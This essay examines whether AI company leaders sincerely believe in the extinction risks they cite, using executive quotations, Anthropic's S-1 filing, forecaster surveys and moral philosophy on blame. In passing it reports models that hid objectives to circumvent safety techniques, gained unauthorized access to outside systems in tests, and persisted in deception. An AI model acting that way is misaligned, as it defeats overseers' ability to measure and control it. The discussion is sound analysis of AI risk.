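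Altman may have changed his mind twice, since the technology changed a great deal over those eleven years. Commercial motives could explain the calm period, when OpenAI had a growing need for investors and relaxed regulators, but they don't explain why his alarm returned while OpenAI was preparing to list its shares. It is therefore unsafe to treat any single quotation as his standing belief.

Differences between what executives say in public and in private suggest that they understate their fears in public. Coxon said he had heard executives who soften their language for the press express fear in private. Executives using fear as marketing would normally exaggerate it in public. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Hubinger also said publicly that the risk from current models was low and that his concern was superintelligence arising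 from "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI systems that help to build more capable successors. That would be an odd way to promote the current product, though a cynic could answer that it assures customers that today's model is safe while promising that future ones will be astonishing.

### The founders' emails

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many of the founders' early emails public. On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In a 24 June email, he proposed a laboratory that would build the first general AI and wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

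These emails match what Altman was publishing at the time, so they count against the idea that he told the public one thing and his partners another. They are weaker evidence than they look, because Musk, who received them, was already famous for his fear of AI and was a possible funder. An ambitious person who felt no fear might have written him the same emails, so they also fit the suspicion about donors in 2015 rather well.

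In private, the founders also sometimes worried about one person controlling AI rather than about extinction. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two other OpenAI co-founders, wrote to Musk about avoiding an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work). Musk feared that Hassabis might create one. Sutskever and Brockman said they feared this too, but objected that Musk's proposed terms could let Musk become the dictator. The emails therefore don't prove that the founders privately expected everyone to die, though a critic might read them that way because of the founders' public statements.

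There is better private evidence that Musk means what he says. He fell out with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, over whether human extinction would be acceptable. According to an account reproduced in *If Anyone Builds It*, Page called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. At the time, Musk had no AI company to promote, and he was quarrelling with a powerful friend.

### What a warning costs

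Warnings of catastrophe mostly don't frighten investors away. If they did, they would be good evidence of sincerity. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) quotes Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, as "far less worried about AI ending humanity" than about operational or security failures that cost money. An investor can't hedge against the end of civilization and would have no use for money afterwards, so it makes sense to ignore that outcome when pricing a share. An executive can therefore talk about doom without losing much support from investors.

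Warnings of catastrophe may do companies more harm with legislators. Cade Metz writes in *Genius Makers* that Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want legislators to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm. Most heads of large technology companies have acted as though Zuckerberg was right. Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that train AI, told the New Yorker in 2023 that the technology was "no different than how microwaves work". If fear of extinction helped sell computing power, Huang would have had more reason than anyone to spread it.

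This is probably the best single argument against the view that the warnings are marketing, but Nvidia and Amazon already had customers and capital. A young laboratory needs to attract researchers who could work anywhere and donors who want a mission, and talking about danger may help it do that.

Amodei answered the charge of spreading doom in a post on X on 15 August 2026. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he denied being too negative. He said his essays give equal space to benefits and risks, and he blamed social media clips for making him sound gloomier than he is. He agreed that the public's negative view of AI was a big problem, but traced it to decades of distrust of companies and governments. He wrote that an advertisement saying AI will cure cancer would not help, but "actually curing cancer" would. Until then, he said, he preferred to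 be honest about the risks.

Amodei's defence is consistent with his record, and he retracted nothing. But he argued that honesty about risk is "no worse" for public credibility than avoiding the subject and may be better. If he is right, his candour does him little harm, and a sceptic should give him less credit for it. He has also adjusted his tone where a warning was unpopular. Ma notes that Amodei softened his forecast about white-collar jobs, and that Altman made a similar change, as their companies neared stock market listings.

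### Whether they act as if they believed it

Coxon's resignation is the clearest case of a speaker acting in line with his words, since he left before any of his Anthropic shares vested. It is stronger evidence about Coxon and the colleagues he described than about the executives who stayed.

Altman's personal preparations are much weaker evidence. The Irreplaceable Education Fund quotes him as saying that he "prep[s] for survival" because of the risk of AI "attack[ing] us". The quotation comes from a 2016 New Yorker profile, in which Altman first described an engineered virus and then named AI and nuclear war as the other popular scenarios. His supplies included guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks. Most of these would help in a pandemic but not against a superintelligence, so they show that he thinks about catastrophes in general.

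Calls for regulation are stronger evidence when the rules would bind the person calling for them. Amodei has asked for compulsory third-party testing like aviation's, according to OECD's *Anthropic CEO Advocates Stronger AI Regulation Amid Potential Risks* (2026). In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering only companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The $20 million start-up in the earlier example would pay nothing under such a rule, so the argument from fixed costs fails. In August, Amodei said Anthropic favours policies that slow the frontier companies and help smaller rivals.

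That doesn't quite rule out the regulatory reading. Amodei also supports a body like FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Large firms can influence such a body, and they can easily comply with rules that copy what they already do. Other companies look worse on this test. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have set binding safety rules for the largest developers. Leaders of OpenAI and Google had signed the extinction statement a year earlier. A company can support regulation and still oppose a particular bill, but a sceptic can fairly count this opposition against them.

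Musk's conduct is the hardest to interpret. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months, and that same month he incorporated xAI. A pause would have helped a newcomer catch up. But his later remarks suggest that he did not invent the fear for commercial reasons, because he would probably then have given a nobler reason for overcoming it. In June 2025 he said he had dragged his feet because he did not want to "make Terminator real", then decided that it was happening anyway and that he would "rather be a participant". He added that even if it turned out badly, he would like to be alive to see it.

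The evidence from spending is thin. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic planned to tell investors that the returns on its safety work were unclear, and that it had to keep releasing models to stay competitive. Spending money without a clear return is mild evidence of real concern. The company's overall direction is evidence against that concern. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who covers AI and worries about extinction, concluded from the final filing that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that the company won't slow down on its own (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Recursive self-improvement is the process Hubinger said he was afraid of.

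Yudkowsky and Soares think someone could believe in a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and still work on the technology that might cause it, even though they have every reason to want the leaders condemned. They point to Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer who died in 1930 when one of his own engines exploded, and argue that people get used to appalling risks. They also distinguish between what people say, what they tell themselves and what they expect to happen. A leader can accept an argument for doom without ever feeling it the way people feel the need to look before crossing a road. A seventh possibility, and perhaps the most likely for some leaders, is that they aren't lying but hold the belief too shallowly for it to govern what they do.

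### Anthropic's registration statement

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic made public its Form S-1, the registration statement a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public. The chief executive has to sign it. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue over a false statement or omission of an important fact in the filing, and the company is liable even for an innocent mistake, a risk that doesn't arise when someone answers a question on stage.

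Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people "within our organization" share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It warned that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It said its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, partly by hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline". The company also wrote that capabilities could "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*), and that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards (extract in Carpenter, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO statement*).

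In a passage that has attracted particular attention, Anthropic wrote that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have the capacity to cover the harm. It kept the warning in its amended filing of 10 November. The passage describes a disaster that most people survive but insurers can't fully cover, such as a cyberattack on a whole country's infrastructure. It can't be about extinction, because nobody would be left to file a claim. Critics can cite it as evidence that Anthropic foresees enormous harm to outsiders, but not as an estimate of the risk of extinction.

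The obvious reply is that risk factors are boilerplate. Ortutay (2026) points out in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that every company that goes public has to list them. Lawyers have more reason to include a danger than to omit it, because shareholders who lose money can sue over a danger the company left out, while hardly anyone can sue over one it mentioned that never happened. A careful lawyer would therefore include extinction even if its probability were 1 percent or far less, and it would still be true to say that it "could" happen. None of the passages that Nolan, Mills and Ortutay quote gives a probability.

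That reply shows that the filing doesn't support Amodei's 25 percent, but it is a less convincing reason to ignore the document. SEC rules discourage companies from listing generic risks that any business might face, and this warning is hardly generic. Mills writes that no other company in modern history has gone to such extremes. If the warning were standard for the industry, Musk's SpaceX, which also builds frontier AI, should have gone as far. The length of the risk section is weaker evidence. Anthropic used 69,800 words and Meta used 15,600, but Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, used 50,400.

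Some sentences in the filing also state present or past facts rather than forecasts. Anthropic says that people inside the company hold the concern, which would be false if they were all pretending. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, though it said it had found no sign of the models pursuing goals of their own. American courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing something as a mere possibility when it has already happened, so lawyers have good reason to get such passages right. The disclosures don't establish what Amodei believes, but they make it very hard for the company to claim later that the concern was only talk.

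Before Anthropic's IPO filing, a writer at the website The State of AI predicted that lawyers would describe the risk of extinction as regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability. This was only partly right, because the filing does include the existential warning in plain words. But a typical passage quoted by Ortutay ends with the warning that safety incidents "could adversely affect our business". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot", because it wanted to sound like a normal company.

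If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic softened its warnings in the document meant to sell its shares, the warnings are harder to explain as marketing. But the founders' letter to shareholders still contains some marketing. It describes a company created in large part to "help the world realize AI’s benefits and avoid its dangers", which makes the danger part of its reason to exist. The head of cyber insurance at Liberty, an insurer, took the warning at face value, calling it "a signal", according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”*.

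### Altman's joke

In early June 2015 Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, spoke at a technology conference that Airbnb hosted in San Francisco. He said, "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world," and added that in the meantime there would be great companies. He had published his blog post on the threat less than four months earlier. He had first emailed Musk about an AI laboratory about ten days before the talk, and he sent a second email within three weeks after it.

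The remark is too strong to be a sincere forecast. "Probably most likely" means a chance above one half, and nothing else Altman wrote that year commits him to odds that high. The February post only ranks threats, and the June email describes a laboratory that could make the technology safe, which would be a strange project for someone who thought the world would probably end. Deep uncertainty doesn't explain the remark any better, because someone who didn't know would say "might" rather than "probably".

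The commercial explanations fit only the second half of Altman's remark. He had no AI product, but his job was to find and fund great companies, and he was telling a room of technologists that AI would create them. The first half adds nothing to that pitch. He did not ask for regulation on that occasion, although he had asked for it in writing that spring.

Yudkowsky and Soares favour peer positioning as the explanation. They say Altman's sentence has a "missing mood", a phrase they take from the economist Bryan Caplan, because it expresses no grief or horror and no urge to do something about the problem. They guess that he wanted to show both that he took AI seriously and that he was relaxed in the face of danger. This explains both halves of the sentence, but so does the simpler reading that he was joking, since a solemn set-up followed by an anticlimax is a common structure for a joke.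 Both readings could be true, because people often joke to impress others.

But a joke can rest on a real opinion, and Altman's would have made little sense if he thought AI was harmless. He wasn't giving a probability of catastrophe, but it is fair to conclude that he had thought about the danger. His February blog post is better evidence of this, because there he wrote about the danger at length and without joking.

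## Can a guess count as awareness of a risk?

A sincere leader may still have no good basis for a percentage. Hinton called such numbers a "gut feeling" and a wild guess, according to Axios. Being aware of something usually means having noticed a fact, as when a driver hears a bridge creak. If 10 or 25 percent is only a feeling, a sceptic can accept that the leaders are honest but deny that they are aware of any risk.

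### The case against the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the objection in detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They ask readers to imagine the two of them announcing an 80 percent chance that aliens will land within ten years. Readers would want to see the evidence, because a probability alone is no reason to believe it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction by AI.

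One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers, who make up the "reference class". Picking a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20 percent, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these are not evidence about whether anyone can build a superintelligence or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies.

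A forecaster with a reliable model can estimate the risk of an event that has never happened. Scientists have never seen an asteroid end a civilization, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Forecasters have no such model for AI, where the outcome depends on future inventions and on how governments respond.

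That leaves the forecaster's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record can't reveal whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. Imagine that Ann and Bob both know the true probability of every event. Ann always reports it. Bob does too, except that he never goes below 1 percent, so he overstates a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Let ε be Bob's floor of 0.01. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the floor affects only about one forecast in a hundred, and Ann's average lead is tiny. It is around ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score, two standard formulas for grading forecasts. Luck adds noise of about √(0.1/*N*) to an average over *N* forecasts. For the noise to fall well below Ann's lead, *N* must be on the order of

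1/ε⁴ = 100 million forecasts (logarithmic score), or 1/ε⁶ = 1 trillion forecasts (Brier score).

Nobody will ever make that many, so Bob's record will look as good as Ann's.

They also suspect that real forecasters lean the way Bob does. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and in some circles a high p(doom) signals commitment to the cause. The logarithmic score also infinitely penalizes anyone who wrongly says "zero", so an unsure forecaster does better to round up.

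This is a persuasive objection to the numbers, but Narayanan and Kapoor apply it only to public policy. They accept that a unique event can have a probability, and object only to governments restricting people's freedom because of a figure that nobody can explain to them. They add that forecasts "may be helpful to companies and other private decision makers", which would include a chief executive deciding whether to train a bigger model. Their argument therefore doesn't justify Amodei in disregarding his own 25 percent estimate, even if it does mean that Congress shouldn't legislate on that basis.

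### What surveys and tournaments have found

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In the autumn of 2023 it invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues to take a survey, and 2,778 of them, or 15 percent, did. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers to three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Each respondent saw only one version.

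| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts how newspapers reduced the results to a 5 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. That summary leaves out disempowerment, which people could survive.

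The answers aren't entirely consistent. People asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave higher figures than people asked about extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first is only one form of the second. Wording made an even bigger difference to the survey's questions about timing. The combined forecast gave machines a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but put the same chance of being able to automate every occupation at 2116, although occupations consist largely of tasks. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. The low estimates came from people who had first seen the odds of other rare events, such as being killed by lightning.

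Critics have also suggested that worried researchers were more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had the same median as everyone else, 5 percent. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it also means that respondents may choose 5 percent simply because they think catastrophe is unlikely but wouldn't rule it out. Grace herself says that experts' predictions are inconsistent and that there is little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable.

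Self-selection does matter in other surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent on a question adapted from the same survey. The paper lists several reasons why this differs from the original survey's result, including who attends such events and the use of ranges instead of free numerical answers.

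A 2022 forecasting tournament brought together 169 participants, including experts on particular threats and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-range questions. They had months to persuade each other, with money on offer for doing so, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The organisers later paired worried experts with sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that, after hearing each other's arguments, the worried experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent, a difference of more than 160-fold.

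The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that the organisers could score by 2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which experts had thought 8.6 percent likely and superforecasters 2.3 percent. But accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk, so the scores are no guide to whose p(doom) to trust, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected.

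These surveys and tournaments took place when AI was far weaker. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned a newer panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years, which most people might survive. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two possible worlds.

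| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A company trying to build AI better than the best humans should look at the bottom row, because it describes the world the company is trying to bring about. The panel's experts and superforecasters disagreed much less about smaller disasters. They gave chances of 62 and 70 percent that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050.

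Some estimates are lower. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave a mean estimate of 5 percent for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100. The paper attributes about 3 of those 5 percentage points to AI.

Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool people can always switch off and one that expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own. The least worried experts knew the least about safety research. Across the whole sample, 63 percent knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. An expert who gives a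 low estimate without having encountered this argument hasn't considered and rejected it. But worry may also lead people to read about safety, and only 10 percent of those Field contacted replied, so the survey can't show that learning the arguments makes people more worried.

Researchers can also favour caution without agreeing on any probability. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of respondents to a newer survey wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. In the 2023 survey, about 35 percent thought slower progress would be better for humanity's future. The questions and samples differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

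### Awareness without a number

The evidence so far gives good reason to think that nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe. Critics of the companies can accept this and reply that a person can be aware of a risk without knowing its probability, as long as they take the harm seriously as a real possibility. On this view, Legg's "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" is good evidence that he was aware of a danger, even though it is useless as a forecast.

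Suppose a doctor learns that a new drug has killed patients in a trial, but the records are so poor that the death rate could be 1 percent or 30 percent. If the doctor gives the drug to 1,000 people, between 10 and 300 of them will probably die. Nobody would accept the excuse that the doctor couldn't have been aware of the risk because the estimates differed by a factor of thirty. The uncertainty doesn't make the risk small, either. If 1 and 30 percent seem equally likely, the chance that the first patient dies is their average, 15.5 percent. Such uncertainty is mostly a reason to run a better trial before prescribing the drug.

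The example is convincing partly because the drug has already killed people, so its death rate cannot be zero. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree about this doctor but say that AI forecasters have no such trial. If the drug had never harmed anyone and the doctor said "ten percent" only to express a bad feeling about it, it would be much less clear that the doctor was aware of any risk. If a bad feeling were enough, anyone who worried about an alien landing would be aware of a risk of one. So the reply needs to require that the possibility rest on a reason other people can examine, even if that reason is too weak to produce a figure. A doctor who had read that a similar compound damaged the livers of rats would have such a reason.

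AI leaders are closer to the doctor with the rat study. They have no past extinctions to count, and past deaths from AI wouldn't help much. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that there have been too few such deaths to show a useful trend, and that a trend would describe today's technology rather than the future systems people fear. But the leaders do have test results, including those in Anthropic's registration statement about models that hid their objectives. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) mentions research in which models kept up deceptive behaviour 85 percent of the time, and a set of simulated crises in which they recommended using tactical nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time. Lohn argues that such results leave experts ignorant of what would happen in a real crisis, where people would decide how far to trust the machine.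 A doctor who has read a rat study is ignorant in much the same way, but still can't claim to have had no warning.

Exaggeration is a more serious problem for the critics than imprecision. If Amodei's 25 percent is ten times too high, the true figure is 2.5 percent and he was still right to see a danger. For the true figure to be one in a million, which most people would no longer call a risk, his estimate would have to be 250,000 times too high. The study by Karger and colleagues shows that errors of that size are possible when college graduates answer an unfamiliar question. They seem less likely in somebody who has worked on the subject for a decade. AI Impacts notes that researchers in its survey who had thought more about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or slightly higher figures, which would be surprising if high estimates were just a beginner's mistake.

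Lohn offers a way to ask what a stated 25 percent rests on. Take a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides. One has a star and two are blank. The evidence for a star covers 1/6 of the die, the evidence against covers 2/6, and the remaining 3/6 is ignorance. You could give the probability of a star as 1/3, since a third of the sides you have seen have one. In general, if *C* is the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe and *N* the strength of the evidence against it, then

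*p* = *C* / (*C* + *N*).

The formula leaves out ignorance, so a person with a great deal of evidence and a person with almost none can give the same answer. If *C* is 0.25 and *N* is 0.75, the speaker has no ignorance and *p* is 25 percent. If *C* is 0.001 and *N* is 0.003, *p* is again 25 percent, but the speaker's ignorance is 99.6 percent. Lohn adds that some speakers may be describing the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe rather than a probability, and may have no evidence against one.

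An executive with full information would know the risk as well as a player who has counted the chambers of the revolver. But if 99.6 percent of the information is missing, the executive is mainly aware of not knowing, and the 25 percent figure depends heavily on assuming that the missing information resembles the rest. Even so, this executive has almost no evidence that a catastrophe won't happen. Most people would blame a doctor who prescribed a drug while knowing so little about it, though perhaps more for failing to find out than for ignoring a known danger. Lohn recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against, which the leaders don't say in their best-known statements.

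In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Molly Hickman of Metaculus (2024) defends stating numbers anyway, replying to Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities let others hold forecasters to account. This reply works better for forecasts of AI progress, which events can prove wrong within a few years, than for forecasts of extinction. Grace argues that policy decisions are implicitly bets on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone writes the guesses down. Likewise, a company executive who dismisses the 25 percent estimate because it is only a guess, and then trains the next model, is relying on a guess that the model will be safe enough.

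### A sincere belief in a risk that does not exist

A person can be afraid of a hole in the ice that isn't there, but can't be aware of it. So even a sincere and well-considered belief amounts to awareness only if there is some risk to be aware of. Whether there is depends on which of three things "risk" refers to:

- Believed risk: a person's credence that the harm will happen.
- Evidence-based risk: the probability that the available information supports, whatever anyone believes.
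- Objective chance: how likely the harm really is, whether or not anybody could find out.

These can come apart, as they do for four doctors who each prescribe a pill.

| What happened | Believed risk | Evidence-based risk | Objective chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor dreamed that a safe and thoroughly tested pill kills one patient in ten, and believes the dream | High | Low | None |
| A careful trial found that the pill kills one in ten, but the factory has filled this bottle with sugar by mistake | High | High | None |
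| The pill passed every test, but has a lethal defect that no test could detect | Low | Low | High |
| Trials found that the pill kills one in ten, and the doctor didn't read them | Low | High | High |

Objective chance is the hardest of the three to apply to AI. Even with a revolver, once the cylinder has stopped, the chamber under the hammer is either loaded or empty, so in one sense the chance is already 1 or 0. The player's evidence supports one in six, which is the right number to act on. The chance of an AI catastrophe also depends on decisions that nobody has made yet. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that nobody has access to an objective probability of doom but still counts experts' subjective estimates as useful for setting priorities.

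Critics who attack the leaders' attitude need to show only that the leaders believe there is a risk, whether or not it is real. "You think this might kill us, and you carry on" fairly describes the doctor with the dream, even though the patients were never in danger. This is also the only accusation that a quotation alone can come close to proving.

Critics who say that the leaders' work endangers people (premise 3) need to show evidence-based risk. A leader's p(doom) is evidence of that risk only to the extent that the leader can judge it reliably. Insiders see models and test results that the public doesn't, and in the 2022 tournament the experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6 percent to the results that AI systems later achieved on four mathematics and language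 benchmarks, while the superforecasters had given 9.7 percent. But someone can predict AI progress well without being able to predict whether AI will kill anyone. The leaders' estimates deserve some weight as testimony, though not enough to establish a risk of 25 percent or anything near it, and critics would do better to rely on the test results themselves.

We can call conduct risky without appealing to objective chance. Otherwise, a drunk driver who got home safely could argue that he took no risk because, given the exact positions of all the other cars that night, he was never going to crash. Sceptics who demand the true odds of extinction before calling anyone's conduct risky wouldn't apply that standard to drunk drivers.

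Even if no data support the leaders' percentages, that doesn't mean the evidence supports zero or any other reassuring number. A reader made a similar objection in a comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, asking how they can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary if the forecasts are this unreliable. To clear the leaders of endangering anyone, a defender has to argue, as Marcus does, that there are positive reasons to think extinction very unlikely. If Marcus is right, the leaders resemble the doctor with the dream, at least on extinction.

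A leader who has given a high estimate would find it awkward to use this defence personally, because it would mean telling the public that the estimate had no basis after years of citing the danger as a reason for the company's safety work. The most sceptical forecasters in the 2022 tournament wouldn't be much help either. Their median estimate was 0.38 percent, or about 1 in 260, and few passengers would board an aircraft if the best available forecasters gave it those odds of crashing. Narayanan and Kapoor warn, however, that even 0.38 percent may be a vast overestimate.

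## Does believing in the risk make imposing it wrong, or only more blameworthy?

Suppose two people run AI labs in the same way. They train models of the same size, run the same safety tests, see the same results and release new models equally fast. One believes her work has a 25 percent chance of killing everyone, while the other believes his has no chance of doing so. If leaders' beliefs make their conduct wrong, she is acting wrongly and he may not be, even though they do the same things.

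### One act, two minds

People can do the right thing for bad reasons. Gibbard's *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts* describes a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture only for the good publicity. The tyrant has done what morality requires, whatever we think of him. W. D. Ross, an Oxford philosopher, argued in 1930 that motives never affect whether an act is right.

War provides the hardest cases for Ross. Many people think an air force may sometimes bomb a weapons factory even though civilians nearby will die, but may never kill the same number of civilians to terrify the rest. The bombers' aims seem to explain the difference. Scanlon (2008) argues in *Moral Dimensions* that this explanation conflates whether the act is permissible with how the agent decided on it. On his view, the agent's reasons affect the act's meaning, which is the significance for other people of the agent's willingness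 to do it, and blame is a response to that meaning.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, another American philosopher, defended a similar division. She thought that a pilot who asks whether he may drop a bomb should consider the target and who will die, and that it would be very odd to tell him to examine his own intentions.

Scanlon and Thomson were writing about reasons and intentions, but their point extends fairly easily to beliefs. A lab head deciding whether she may train a model needs to know about the model, not about how worried she is. If a leader's beliefs settled whether training was permissible, a company could make an impermissible training run permissible by replacing a worried chief executive with one who wasn't worried.

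On this view, either both lab heads may do the work or neither may, but the worrier's decision has a worse meaning. It shows that she will accept what she believes is a one-in-four chance that eight billion people will die. This gives them a reason to resent her that doesn't apply to the sceptic, even if her work is permissible.

### Three drugs

If beliefs don't make a risky act wrong, perhaps the facts do. Thomson discussed a woman who turns on her stove and, through a freak accident, causes her neighbour's death. Thomson held that the woman was permitted to turn on the stove but ought not to have caused the death. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman objects that the two claims can't both be true. He accepts the first and rejects the second.

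Frank Jackson's drug case is the best-known reason to doubt that the facts alone decide what someone ought to do. A doctor is treating a patient with a skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it but not cure it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, and the doctor can't tell which is which. Suppose relief is worth 90, a cure is worth 100 and death is worth −1,000. Drug A has a value of 90, while B and C each have an expected value of

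½ × 100 + ½ × (−1,000) = −450.

The doctor ought to prescribe A, even though she knows it isn't the best drug for this patient. So what she ought to do must depend on her information as well as the facts.

Jackson used the agent's own probabilities, whereas Zimmerman uses the evidence available to the agent. They agree about this doctor, whose beliefs match her evidence, but they can disagree about the lab heads. Let *p* be the probability of disaster, *b* the value of success and *c* the cost of disaster. Building the system has a positive expected value only if (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc*, or

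*c*/*b* < (1 − *p*)/*p*.

If the chance of disaster is 25 percent, the right-hand side is 3, so the worrier should build only if disaster would be less than three times as bad as success would be good. If the chance is zero, there is no limit on how bad disaster could be, so the sceptic should build if success would bring any benefit.

| What permissibility depends on | The worrier | The sceptic |
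|---|---|---|
| The facts | Wrong if the work will end in disaster | Wrong if the work will end in disaster |
| The available evidence | Wrong if the evidence supports too high a risk | Wrong if the evidence supports too high a risk |
| The agent's own beliefs | Wrong unless success would be very good indeed | Permissible |

Only the version in the bottom row makes a leader's p(doom) decisive, and it is the hardest to accept, because it implies that the doctor who prescribed a lethal pill without reading the trials did nothing wrong. On Zimmerman's version, the doctor did act wrongly, because the trials were available. Zimmerman's version also fits how people argue about AI, which is by citing test results and past failures rather than asking how anyone feels. If Zimmerman is right, a public estimate can't make a lab's work wrong, though it may be a small part of the evidence that the work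 is dangerous.

### Culpability as a choice

Belief matters much more to blame than to wrongness. Alexander and Ferzan (2018), in *Crime and Culpability*, restate a theory from their 2009 book of the same name, in which one kind of culpability replaces the four states of mind in the Model Penal Code. Simons explains in a review of that book, *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, that the theory holds people culpable for choosing to impose a risk that is too high given their reasons, with the risk measured by their own estimate. Culpability increases as the harm seems more probable to them and as their reasons get worse. Knowledge that someone will die is the extreme case of a high estimate, and a wish to kill is usually an extreme case of a bad reason.

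For Alexander and Ferzan, culpability does not depend on results. A driver who speeds round a blind bend and meets nobody is as culpable as one who kills a family. The worrier is therefore culpable now, whether or not a disaster follows, unless she has extraordinarily good reasons for going ahead. They would not blame the sceptic at all, because he sees no risk and so has not chosen to impose one.

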